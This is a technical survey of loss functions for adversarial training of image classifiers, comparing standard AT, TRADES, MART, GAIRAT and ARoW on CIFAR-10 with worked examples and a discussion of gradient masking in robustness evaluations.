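# Surrogate losses for adversarial training beyond standard AT and TRADES

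## What standard adversarial training and TRADES minimise

Adversarial training is a way to make neural networks, especially image classifiers, harder to fool. A change too small for a person to notice can make an ordinarily trained network misclassify a picture with high confidence. Adversarial training attacks the network with such changes throughout training and teaches it to classify the altered pictures correctly. The method took its present form in 2017 and is still the reference point. For example, *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on variants that need less computation, starts from the 2017 objective and describes the method as a leading defence.

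Adversarial training aims to reduce how often a network errs under attack. Gradient descent cannot minimise this error rate directly, so it minimises a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the error rate. The usual baselines are the surrogate losses used in standard adversarial training (AT) and TRADES, and most later proposals alter one of them.

### The threat model and the target

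A threat model defines what the attacker may do. The most common one in this literature uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. The attacker may change all 3,072 colour values in an image at once, each by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. With values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, this budget is ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. The allowed perturbations δ satisfy ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where the norm is the largest absolute change to any value, so the perturbed images lie in a box around the original.

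The target is the worst-case classification error. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, write the problem as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{\arg\max_i f_\theta(x+\delta)_i \neq y\}\Big]$$

Here θ denotes the network's weights, and f_θ(x + δ) denotes its class scores (logits) for the perturbed image. The indicator equals 1 if the highest score belongs to a wrong class. The inner maximum equals 1 if any allowed perturbation causes a mistake, so the average is the share of images on which a perfect attacker would succeed.

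Gradients can't guide the minimisation of this error because the indicator only takes the values 0 and 1. A small change in the weights leaves the top class unchanged for almost every image, so the slope is zero, and where the top class does change, the error jumps. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), who introduced TRADES in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, add that minimising this error is NP-hard in general, even when ε is zero.

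The standard approach is to minimise a differentiable upper bound on the error. Cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class, is such a bound when the logarithm has base 2, because if the top class is wrong, the true class has probability at most one half and the loss is at least 1. With natural logarithms, as used below, the threshold is 0.693. Lowering the average cross-entropy therefore lowers an upper bound on the error. This reasoning works only for the learner. As Robey and colleagues object, an attacker who raises an upper bound does not necessarily raise the error.

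### Standard adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the cross-entropy ℓ in place of the indicator and kept the rest:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. For the attack they used projected gradient descent (PGD), whose update is

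$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{proj}\Big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta\, \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(k)}),\, y)\Big)$$

For one training image it runs as follows.

1. Pick a random starting point in the box, with each coordinate of δ between −8/255 and 8/255.
2. Run x + δ through the network, compute the cross-entropy against the true label, and backpropagate to the pixels. The result is one slope for each of the 3,072 values.
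3. Keep only the sign of each slope and move each value by a fixed step α in that direction. When the limit is on the largest single change, the steepest route moves every coordinate by the full step.
4. Clip any coordinate that has left the box back to its limit, and any pixel that has left the valid range back into it.
5. Repeat from the second step until the budget of steps runs out, and pass the final x + δ to the learner.

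The learner then treats δ as a constant and takes a gradient step on the weights, using the loss at the attacked image. By Danskin's theorem, this step is in a descent direction for the worst-case loss if the loss function is smooth and δ is an exact maximiser. Neither condition holds for a real network, so Mądry and colleagues relied on the observation that the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

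Madry and colleagues also had to show that PGD finds perturbations nearly as damaging as the worst ones. For each of a handful of test images, they restarted it from 100,000 random points. The runs ended at many different places in the box, but the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. On CIFAR-10 they trained with seven steps of size 2 (on the 0 to 255 scale), enough to travel 14 units in a box 16 wide. The resulting network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack (PGD-20). The same architecture with ordinary training classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly. Zhang and colleagues reported that the extra passes typically make adversarial training more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

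### TRADES

Standard AT never evaluates its loss on the unaltered image. Zhang and colleagues wanted a loss in which accuracy and robustness appear as separate terms, so that one can be weighted against the other. They began with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and a single score f(x) whose sign is the prediction. A network errs under attack on an image in one of two exclusive ways. Either it misclassifies the unaltered image already, or it classifies that image correctly but a decision boundary lies within reach of the attacker. Hence

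$$R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f) = R_{\mathrm{nat}}(f) + R_{\mathrm{bdy}}(f)$$

that is, robust error equals clean error plus boundary error.

"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" gives a toy example in which the two terms conflict. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that follows the stripes has no clean error, but its robust error is 100% because every point lies within ε of a boundary. A classifier that always answers +1 has a clean error and a robust error of 50%. The second classifier is useless in practice, but it is the better of the two if only robustness matters.

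Both terms still count mistakes, so both need a surrogate. For clean error, Zhang and colleagues take any loss φ that is classification-calibrated, meaning that at each input a score with the wrong sign costs strictly more, on average over the labels, than the best score does. Earlier theory then bounds the excess clean error by an increasing function of the excess surrogate loss, written ψ⁻¹. For boundary error, suppose that a boundary lies within reach of x. Then f(x) and f(x′) have opposite signs for some allowed x′, and for a continuous network their product passes through zero somewhere in the box. At that point φ equals φ(0), which the theorem requires to be at least 1. So the maximum of φ over the box is at least 1 whenever the boundary error is 1, and it bounds that error from above. Together:

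$$R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f) - R^*_{\mathrm{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f) - R^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E}\max_{x'} \phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)$$

where the starred quantities are the lowest achievable values and λ is any positive number. The label y has dropped out of the last term, which compares the network's prediction on the attacked image with its own prediction on the clean one.

Getting from this bound to the loss that people train takes some liberties, and the paper labels its extensions heuristics. It drops ψ⁻¹ and leaves λ to absorb the difference. It replaces φ by a multi-class loss, and 1/λ moves from inside the function to a multiplier in front of it. That multiplier is the weight now usually written β. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, give the penalty in its familiar form, a Kullback–Leibler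 (KL) divergence. With the clean prediction first, the loss is

$$\ell(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where the KL term compares the class probabilities computed from the scores. Gowal and colleagues put the attacked prediction first, and Zhang and colleagues allow either order. The theorem, together with a matching lower bound for the least favourable distributions, concerns two classes and does not cover this ten-class loss.

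TRADES also changes the attack, which still uses PGD but increases the divergence from the clean prediction, without using the label. This divergence is at its minimum of zero at the unaltered image, so its gradient there is also zero, and the attack therefore starts by adding a little random noise. Because the penalty needs no labels, training can also apply it to unlabelled images.

A larger β increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. In the 2019 experiments on a small CIFAR-10 network, raising β from 1 to 5 increased accuracy under PGD-20 from 44.7% to 50.6% and reduced clean accuracy from 87.0% to 81.7%. With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 56.6% under PGD-20 and 84.9% clean accuracy, compared with 47.0% and 87.3% for Mądry and colleagues' model. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, finds that the newest robust models come closer to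 the clean accuracy of ordinary models than the early ones did, but the gap is still substantial, especially on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100.

### A three-class example

Suppose there are three classes and the first is the true one. The network gives the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) on the clean image and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) on the attacked image, which it misclassifies.

The AT loss is −ln 0.4 = 0.916. The TRADES loss starts from the clean cross-entropy, −ln 0.7 = 0.357. The divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) = 0.2085, and with β = 6 the total is 0.357 + 6 × 0.2085 = 1.61. (In the opposite order the divergence would be 0.234.) The two totals are on different scales, so comparing 0.916 with 1.61 means nothing. What matters is how each loss moves when the attacked prediction changes and the clean one stays put:

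| Attacked prediction | Correct? | AT loss | TRADES loss (β = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | no | 0.916 | 1.61 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | yes | 0.916 | 1.56 |
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | yes | 0.357 | 0.357 |
| (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | yes | 0.105 | 1.38 |

The AT loss depends only on the probability that the network gives the true class on the attacked image. It is therefore the same for the first two rows, although one is a misclassification and the other is not, and lowest for the last row. The TRADES loss adds the clean cross-entropy to a penalty for disagreement between the clean and attacked predictions. It also differs little between the first two rows, but the penalty is large in the last row because the attacked prediction is far from the clean one, even though it moved towards the true class. If the network gave (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) on both images, the penalty would be zero even though both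 predictions are wrong, leaving only the clean cross-entropy of 0.916.

The example also shows how TRADES loses clean accuracy. The penalty pulls the two predictions towards each other, so it raises the true class's probability on the attacked image and lowers it on the clean one. The clean cross-entropy contributes −0.30 to the slope of the TRADES loss with respect to the true class's score on the clean image, and the penalty contributes +0.246 for each unit of β. At β = 1 the slope is about −0.05, so a training step still raises the score. At β = 6 it is about +1.18, so the step lowers the score and makes the network less sure of the correct answer on the clean image. A real network shares its weights between both predictions and among all images, so its scores do not move independently like this, but the penalty still pushes the clean score down.

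### How researchers measure the result

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The attack has to be stated because a better one might succeed where it failed, so any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure.

Gradient masking is the main way the measurement goes wrong. It occurs when a network's gradients mislead a weak attack, making the network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace one cause to the cross-entropy, whose gradient vanishes as the probability of the true class approaches 1. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant drives that probability to 1 without changing any decision. One published CIFAR-10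 defence kept 79.7% accuracy against Croce and Hein's own PGD variant run on the cross-entropy, but 40.2% against their full set of attacks. The training loss can also cause masking. Gowal and colleagues trained a large network with MART, a loss that treats misclassified examples differently from correctly classified ones, and measured 71.1% accuracy under PGD-20 but 60.6% under stronger attacks.

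Croce and Hein's remedy is AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks with no settings to tune:

- a version of PGD that adapts its own step size, run on the cross-entropy;
- the same algorithm run on a loss that divides the gap between two class scores by a second gap between scores, so that rescaling the scores has no effect;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision;
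- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four of AutoAttack's attacks fail on it. On 49 deterministic models from recent papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in every case but one, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points. The drops were fairly small for standard AT and TRADES, with the Mądry model falling from 47.0% to 44.0% and TRADES from 56.4% to 53.1%. *RobustBench* (2020) is a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, and *VanillaBench* describes it as the most widely used benchmark of its kind.

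Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks get worse if they train for too long. In their rerun of the Mądry experiment, the error under attack on test images reached a low of 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then climbed to 51.4% by the end, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They named this robust overfitting. It widens the robust generalisation gap, which is robust accuracy on training data minus robust accuracy on test data, and some researchers link it to how sharply the loss rises when the weights change. It also appeared on three other image datasets and in TRADES, whose error under attack rose from a low of 44.1% to 50.6%. Catastrophic overfitting is a different failure that mostly occurs in low-compute training with one-step attacks. As Teymourian and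 colleagues describe it, accuracy under multi-step attacks collapses to nearly zero within a few epochs.

Early stopping is the simple remedy. It keeps the weights that had the highest robust accuracy during training, measured on images held out from the training set. With 1,000 held-out images, Rice and colleagues obtained a test error of 46.9% on a smaller network, against 46.7% for the best checkpoint in hindsight. They found that weight penalties and two common forms of data augmentation, each used alone, did no better than early stopping.

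The published TRADES result came from an early checkpoint, but the Mądry model that it beat by more than nine points was not stopped early. When Rice and colleagues trained the same architecture with standard AT and early stopping, its error under PGD-20 was 42.3%, slightly lower than the 43.4% reported for TRADES. Gowal and colleagues then stopped both methods early and used stronger attacks. TRADES reached 51.9% robust accuracy against 50.8% for standard AT, but its clean accuracy was about two points lower. The gain from the loss itself therefore seems closer to one point than nine.

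### Where a loss can be changed

Standard adversarial training and TRADES fit one template. For each training image, an attack finds a perturbation by maximising some function. The learner then minimises a classification term plus an optional penalty, taking a weighted average over the images. A designer can change this template at three points.

Standard AT and TRADES give every training image equal weight, whether the network classifies it easily or it lies right at a decision boundary. Some other losses, such as MART, weight images unequally.

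TRADES penalises the KL divergence between two sets of predicted probabilities, a term that standard AT lacks. *THAT* (2021) compares the network's internal features instead, on the grounds that with many classes the near-zero probabilities dominate the TRADES objective.

In standard AT the attacker maximises the same cross-entropy that the learner minimises, and in TRADES both work on the same divergence, but the procedure doesn't require them to share an objective. In *Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distil the literature into a general algorithm that takes the attack loss and the training loss as separate inputs. In Robey and colleagues' method, the attacker maximises a wrong class's score minus the true class's score, while the learner still minimises cross-entropy.

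## The case for weighting examples by difficulty

Standard AT and TRADES weight all training images equally, but some images are harder than others. An adversarially trained network classifies some correctly under every perturbation the attacker is allowed, others correctly only when they are unaltered, and the rest incorrectly even without an attack. Several losses put more weight on the harder images, on the argument that the easy ones are already safe and more training on them gains little.

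Cross-entropy already gives harder examples more weight. Its slope with respect to the true class's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability the model assigns to that class. An attacked image with p = 0.4 therefore has a slope of −0.6, six times as steep as one with p = 0.9. The losses below increase this emphasis but differ in which images they treat as hard.

### Leaving hard examples unattacked

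Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) note in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* that an adversarial example is normally an altered version of an image the network classifies correctly. Standard AT also attacks and trains on images the network already misclassifies, even though the attack has no correct answer to overturn. They wanted to know whether these images affect robustness differently from the rest.

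In "Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples", Wang et al. (2020) trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with standard AT, using ten PGD steps and ε = 8/255. It classified 87% of the clean training images correctly. They set aside the 13% that it got wrong and an equally large set that it got right. Then they retrained the network several times, each time changing how they treated one of the two sets, and measured robust accuracy on test images with PGD-20.

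| Change during retraining | Applied to misclassified images | Applied to correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|
| No attack at all | Robust accuracy drops sharply | Slight drop |
| One-step attack instead of PGD | Almost no effect | Robust accuracy drops |
| Extra KL penalty, as in TRADES | Large gain | Smaller gain |

The first row is the main evidence that misclassified images matter. It is weaker evidence for giving them extra weight, because removing an image from adversarial training is a much bigger change than adjusting its weight. The comparison also mixes the effect of being on the wrong side of a decision boundary with the effect of distance from one, since many of the correctly classified images probably lie far from any boundary. In the second row, the correctly classified images are the ones that need the stronger attack. The third row bears most directly on the choice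 of loss, and Wang and colleagues based their loss on it.

### MART

Their method is misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART). Write h(x) for the class that the network predicts and x̂ for the attacked image. For an image that the network classifies correctly when clean, MART's starting point counts one error if the attacked prediction is wrong. For an image that it misclassifies when clean, it counts a further error if the attacked prediction differs from the clean one. The two cases combine into

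$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{h(\hat{x}_i)\neq y_i\} + \mathbf{1}\{h(x_i)\neq h(\hat{x}_i)\}\cdot\mathbf{1}\{h(x_i)\neq y_i\}\Big]$$

Wang and colleagues reason that a network that can't classify the clean image may not be able to classify the attacked one either, so the extra term rewards a stable output instead. The term would be redundant for correctly classified images, since any change to a correct prediction makes it wrong.

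Each indicator needs a surrogate. The KL divergence replaces the one for a changed prediction. The one for a misclassified clean image becomes 1 − p_y(x), where p_y is the probability of the true class, so the weight varies smoothly instead of switching on and off. The first indicator becomes a boosted cross-entropy, abbreviated BCE (the same letters usually stand for binary cross-entropy, a different loss):

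$$\mathrm{BCE}(p(\hat{x}),y) = -\log p_y(\hat{x}) - \log\Big(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(\hat{x})\Big)$$

The first part is ordinary cross-entropy, and the second grows as the strongest wrong class gains probability. The loss for one image is then

$$\mathrm{BCE}(p(\hat{x}),y) + \lambda\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\hat{x})\big)$$

where λ has the role that β has in TRADES. The attacker still runs PGD on ordinary cross-entropy.

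In the three-class example from the previous section, the clean prediction is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the attacked one is (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The boosted cross-entropy is −ln 0.4 − ln(1 − 0.5) = 0.916 + 0.693 = 1.609. The KL divergence is 0.2085 as before, and with λ = 6 the penalty is 6 × 0.3 × 0.2085 = 0.375. The total is 1.98. As before, only comparisons within a column mean anything:

| Attacked prediction | Correct? | AT | TRADES (β = 6) | MART (λ = 6) |
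|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | no | 0.916 | 1.61 | 1.98 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | yes | 0.916 | 1.56 | 1.63 |
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | yes | 0.357 | 0.357 | 0.580 |
| (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | yes | 0.105 | 1.38 | 0.464 |

The first two rows differ by 0.35 in MART loss, far more than under AT or TRADES, and nearly all of that difference comes from the second part of the boosted cross-entropy. MART also gives the last row the lowest loss, as AT does, because the weight shrinks the penalty. The multiplier on the KL term is 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 for this image. It would be 0.3 for an image whose true class has a clean probability of 0.95 and 5.4 for one at 0.1, whereas TRADES uses 6 for all of them.

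The weight also weakens the downward pressure on clean confidence. In the first row, MART's slope with respect to the true class's clean score is +0.18, compared with +1.18 for TRADES. This is because the weight makes the penalty smaller, and higher confidence on the clean image shrinks it further.

On WideResNet-34-10, a wide 34-layer network, MART's best checkpoint reached 58.6% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 56.4% for TRADES and 52.7% for standard AT. By the end of training, these accuracies had fallen to 57.4%, 53.2% and 49.3%, so robust overfitting hurt MART less than the other two. MART also beat TRADES by 2.6 points under an attack on the gap between class scores. Clean accuracy was 84.2% for both MART and TRADES and 87.3% for AT.

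### Where MART's gain comes from

Of the two changes that MART combines, only the weight 1 − p_y(x) concerns difficulty, because it singles out images that the network gets wrong. The other change, the boosted cross-entropy, applies to every attacked image in the same way.

Wang and colleagues removed or replaced the parts of the loss one at a time on ResNet-18, a smaller network. Replacing the boosted cross-entropy with ordinary cross-entropy lowered robust accuracy substantially, and it stayed lower throughout training. Removing the weight, so that every image's KL penalty counted equally, also lowered it throughout. The KL term mattered mostly late in training, when it reduced overfitting. Both the boosted loss and the weighting therefore improved robustness, at least against PGD-20.

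However, the test of the weighting held λ at 6, so removing the weight also made the penalty much stronger on easy images. Some of the damage may come from a penalty that is too strong overall, and retuning λ for the unweighted version would make the test fairer. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues applied the weighted penalty to a growing share of the training images, and robust accuracy rose steadily. But they chose those images at random, so the result is stronger evidence for the penalty than for weighting images by difficulty.

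### Weighting by distance to the boundary

MART measures difficulty by the clean prediction. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) introduces GAIRAT, which measures it by how close the clean image lies to a decision boundary. GAIRAT gives larger weights to "attackable" images, which lie near a boundary, than to "guarded" images, which lie far from one.

Nobody can compute the distance to the boundary cheaply in a deep network, so GAIRAT counts attack steps. Let κ be the number of PGD steps needed before the network misclassifies the image, capped at the total number of steps T. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy on the attacked image, multiplied by

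$$w = \frac{1+\tanh\big(5\,(1-2\kappa/T)\big)}{2}$$

With T = 10, an image that is misclassified after two attack steps gets a weight of 0.998. The weight drops to 0.5 at five steps, 0.0025 at eight, and about 0.00005 for an image that is still classified correctly after all ten. The method rescales the weights to average 1, and keeps them equal early in training, when the decision boundaries are still too inaccurate for the step count to be informative. Counting the steps requires no extra computation because training runs the attack anyway. But the rule nearly removes the guarded images from the training set, which is far more drastic than anything in MART.

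MAIL (2021) keeps the idea but replaces the step count, which must be a whole number, with a continuous measure. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) describes MAIL as weighting attacked images by how close they are to the boundary, measured with three types of probabilistic margin. A probabilistic margin is the probability of the true class minus the highest other probability. In the running example, it is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 on the clean image and 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 on the attacked one. Images with smaller margins are harder and get larger weights.

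GAIRAT's own results looked strong. Trained on CIFAR-10 alone, its model reached 53.8% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 46.7% for the standard AT model, though its clean accuracy was about one point lower.

### ARoW: weights from a bound

The rules so far rest on experiments and intuition. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (Yang, Kong and Kim) derives its rule from the decomposition of robust error into the sum of clean error and boundary error, which is also the basis of TRADES. The method is called anti-robust weighted regularisation (ARoW).

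To bound the boundary error, let z be a perturbed image in the box that changes the prediction, if one exists.

1. If a boundary error occurs, the prediction at z differs from the clean prediction.
2. A boundary error requires a correct clean prediction, so the prediction at z is wrong.
3. If the prediction at z is wrong, the true class has a probability of less than one half there (leaving ties aside).

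Hence

$$R_{\mathrm{rob}} \;\le\; R_{\mathrm{nat}} + \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq h(z)\}\cdot\mathbf{1}\{p_y(z)<\tfrac{1}{2}\}\Big]$$

TRADES has a counterpart to the first indicator but not to the second, and the second is where the weights come from. Yang and colleagues replace it with 2(1 − p_y(x̂)), which is above 1 whenever the probability is below one half. As in TRADES, the KL divergence stands in for the changed prediction, so the loss is

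$$\ell_{\mathrm{LS}}(f_\theta(x),y) + 2\lambda\,\big(1-p_y(\hat{x})\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\hat{x})\big)$$

Here ℓ_LS is cross-entropy on the clean image with label smoothing, which gives every class a small share of the target probability. Yang and colleagues use label smoothing to get more accurate probabilities, which the weights now depend on. They concede that the KL divergence is not an upper bound on the indicator it replaces. The bound therefore motivates the weights, but the final loss does not bound the robust error.

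In the three-class example, with λ = 3 and no label smoothing, ARoW multiplies the KL term by 6 × 0.6 = 3.6, and the loss is 0.357 + 0.751 = 1.11. When the attacked prediction improves to (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the multiplier drops to 0.6 and the loss to 0.46, compared with 1.38 for TRADES. ARoW thus removes most of the penalty that TRADES puts on an attacked prediction for being more correct than the clean one.

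ARoW and MART have similar formulas but give large weights to different images. An image contributes to boundary error when the network classifies the clean version correctly but misclassifies the attacked version. If the network is also confident on the clean version, ARoW gives the image a large weight and MART gives it a small one. MART gives the most weight to images that the network misclassifies even when clean, which add nothing to boundary error.

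Yang and colleagues support this point with a second bound, in which the factor multiplying the changed prediction is 2p_y(x). This factor increases with p_y(x), while MART's factor, 1 − p_y(x), decreases. Their proof assumes that a correct prediction gives the true class a probability above one half, which holds with two classes but not with more. For example, if the predicted probabilities are (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and the first class is the true one, the prediction is correct with a probability of only 0.4. With C classes, a correct prediction only guarantees a probability of at least 1/C, so the factor 2 would have to become C, though the weighting would still run in the opposite direction to MART's.

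They also trained a network with these reversed weights. Its clean accuracy was 88.5%, compared with 83.2% for MART, and its accuracy under the most damaging of AutoAttack's four attacks was 54.8%, compared with 51.3%. These results count against MART, but the reversed loss also replaced the boosted cross-entropy with a smoothed clean cross-entropy, so the weights may not explain all of the improvement.

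The main comparison, on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10, gave these accuracies in per cent:

| Method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 87.0 | 57.5 | 54.0 |
| TRADES | 85.9 | 56.8 | 54.3 |
| MART | 83.2 | 57.8 | 51.8 |
| GAIRAT | 85.4 | 67.3 | 46.4 |
| ARoW | 87.7 | 58.4 | 55.2 |

ARoW beat TRADES by 0.8 points under AutoAttack and by 1.8 on clean images. Part of that advantage comes from the training recipe. ARoW uses label smoothing, and adding it to TRADES narrowed the robust gap to 0.5 points. All five methods also used stochastic weight averaging, which averages the network's weights over the later part of training. Without it, ARoW's robust accuracy was 52.95%, compared with 53.16% for TRADES, though its clean accuracy was still two points higher. Yang and colleagues also picked each checkpoint by its accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack on the test images,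 which may inflate every method's results somewhat.

On ResNet-18, ARoW could improve on TRADES in either robust or clean accuracy, depending on λ. One setting gave 51.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 49.6% for TRADES, with about the same clean accuracy. A smaller λ matched TRADES under AutoAttack and raised clean accuracy from 82.4% to 85.3%. ARoW's weighting therefore seems to improve the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy more reliably than it improves robustness itself.

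The gains also fall mostly on the harder examples, which the weights emphasize. Yang and colleagues grouped the test images by the probability that a standard AT model gives the true class under attack. Among the images below 0.3, TRADES classified 317 correctly under ten-step PGD and ARoW classified 357. Among those above 0.7, the counts were 3,524 and 3,529. Accuracy on cats, the hardest class, rose from 65.9% to 75.1% on clean images and from 26.1% to 30.2% under PGD-20. Robust accuracy on frogs, one of the easier classes, fell by about four points.

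### Gradient masking in GAIRAT and MART

In the table above, robust accuracy is between 2.5 and 3.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20 for standard AT, TRADES and ARoW. The drop is 6 points for MART and 21 for GAIRAT, which falls from first place by a wide margin to last.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj, Masi and colleagues, 2021) had already found the problem with a simple change to PGD. During the attack, the network's scores were multiplied by 10 before being turned into probabilities, which changes the gradient of the cross-entropy but not the network's decisions. GAIRAT's accuracy fell from the reported 53.8% to 43.9%. The same change made the attack weaker against the standard AT model, whose accuracy rose from 46.7% to 52.6%. Under the stronger of the two attacks on each model, standard AT was more robust,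 with 46.7% accuracy against GAIRAT's 43.9%.

Hitaj and colleagues attribute the effect to the weighting, which masks the gradients that PGD relies on. A small calculation shows how scaling the scores can help an attacker. Suppose the scores are 0.2, 0.1 and 0, with the true class first. The two wrong classes then have probabilities of 0.33 and 0.30. The cross-entropy gradient raises each wrong score in proportion to its probability, so the attack pushes both up almost equally. Multiplying the scores by 10 changes the probabilities to 0.24 and 0.09, and the attack then mainly raises the higher of the two wrong scores. If GAIRAT leaves the scores of many images close together, as the result suggests, ordinary PGD wastes much of each step on wrong classes other than the closest one.

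Yang and colleagues' results for individual attacks support the diagnosis. Their GAIRAT model kept 67.3% accuracy under PGD-20 but 55.2% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. An attack that uses gradients should lower accuracy more than one that doesn't, but PGD-20 left it 12 points higher. The version of PGD in AutoAttack that is unaffected by the scale of the scores reduced accuracy to 46.5%.

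The GAIRAT paper reported that an evaluation with 200 small PGD steps barely reduced robust accuracy. Hitaj and colleagues see that result as a symptom of misleading gradients, which extra steps do not correct. GAIRAT does retain real robustness, since a version trained with additional images kept 59% accuracy under AutoAttack. But Yang and colleagues list 59.6% for a TRADES model trained with additional images, so GAIRAT's weights don't appear to have added anything.

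MART is a milder and less obvious case. In the original paper, Wang and colleagues gave several reasons to rule out masking. PGD-20 did more damage than a one-step attack, attacks with access to the network did more than attacks transferred from another network, and a gradient-free attack did no better than PGD. The last finding holds up. Yang and colleagues' MART model kept 58.6% accuracy under Square Attack, which is gradient-free, and 56.3% under AutoAttack's PGD on the cross-entropy, so MART's gradients are informative.

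MART is less robust when the attack does not maximise cross-entropy. The same MART model's accuracy fell to 51.9% under PGD on the rescaled score gap and to 51.3% under FAB. ARoW matched MART under PGD on cross-entropy, at 56.4%, but kept 55.2% and 56.7% under the other two attacks. Gowal and colleagues measured a drop of more than ten points in their large MART network, which fits this pattern.

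*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020), which shares two authors with MART, describes a failure that checks like MART's can miss. When an attack maximises the highest wrong score minus the true score, its gradient is the sum of a part that raises the wrong score and a part that lowers the true one. If the two parts point in opposite directions and one is much larger, the larger one determines the attack's direction. In the paper's one-dimensional example, the attacker may move an input at 0 anywhere between −2 and +2. The part that lowers the true score is larger and points right, so the attack ends at +2, where the classifier is still correct, even though it would have succeeded at −2.

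To remedy this, Ma and colleagues first attack one score alone, alternating between the two over several restarts, and then attack the full difference. For six of 17 defences, this lowered accuracy by more than two points relative to the best other single attack. Something similar may happen in MART, because its boosted term trains the network to hold down the strongest wrong class at the points a cross-entropy attack finds, while other attacks search elsewhere. Ma and colleagues also name label smoothing as a major cause of imbalance, which is a reason for some caution about ARoW, although its AutoAttack accuracy was almost the same with smoothing (55.15%) and without it (55.01%).

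Later results agree with these findings. In Wang and Liu's 2025 experiments on ResNet-18, MART beat standard AT by 2.4 points under PGD-20, but both scored 46.7% under AutoAttack, and MART's clean accuracy was five points lower. For WideResNet-34-10, they report 41.8% for GAIRAT and 43.3% for MAIL, against 52.7% for standard AT with weight averaging. Averaging can't explain a gap of that size, since it added only 2.6 points to standard AT in Yang and colleagues' tests. MART does better on CIFAR-100, where Yang and colleagues measured 29.7% for MART under AutoAttack, 29.1% for TRADES and 30.4% for ARoW.

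### Are hard examples already over-trained?

All these methods assume that the network has not learned the hard examples well enough. Wang and Liu tested that assumption by measuring how far an attack moves the network's scores. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and computed the mean squared difference between its scores on the clean and altered versions of each image. They did this separately for images that the network then classified correctly and incorrectly.

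Random noise moved the scores of an ordinarily trained network further on the images it got wrong, as expected. With standard AT the pattern reversed, and PGD-20 moved the scores less on the images where the attack succeeded. Wang and Liu conclude that adversarial training has already over-trained the hard examples. The perturbation hardly changes the network's output, but the decision boundary is too close for that to help. In their view, training for an even smaller change teaches the network to treat the perturbation as noise, which discards information that could have moved the boundary to a better place.

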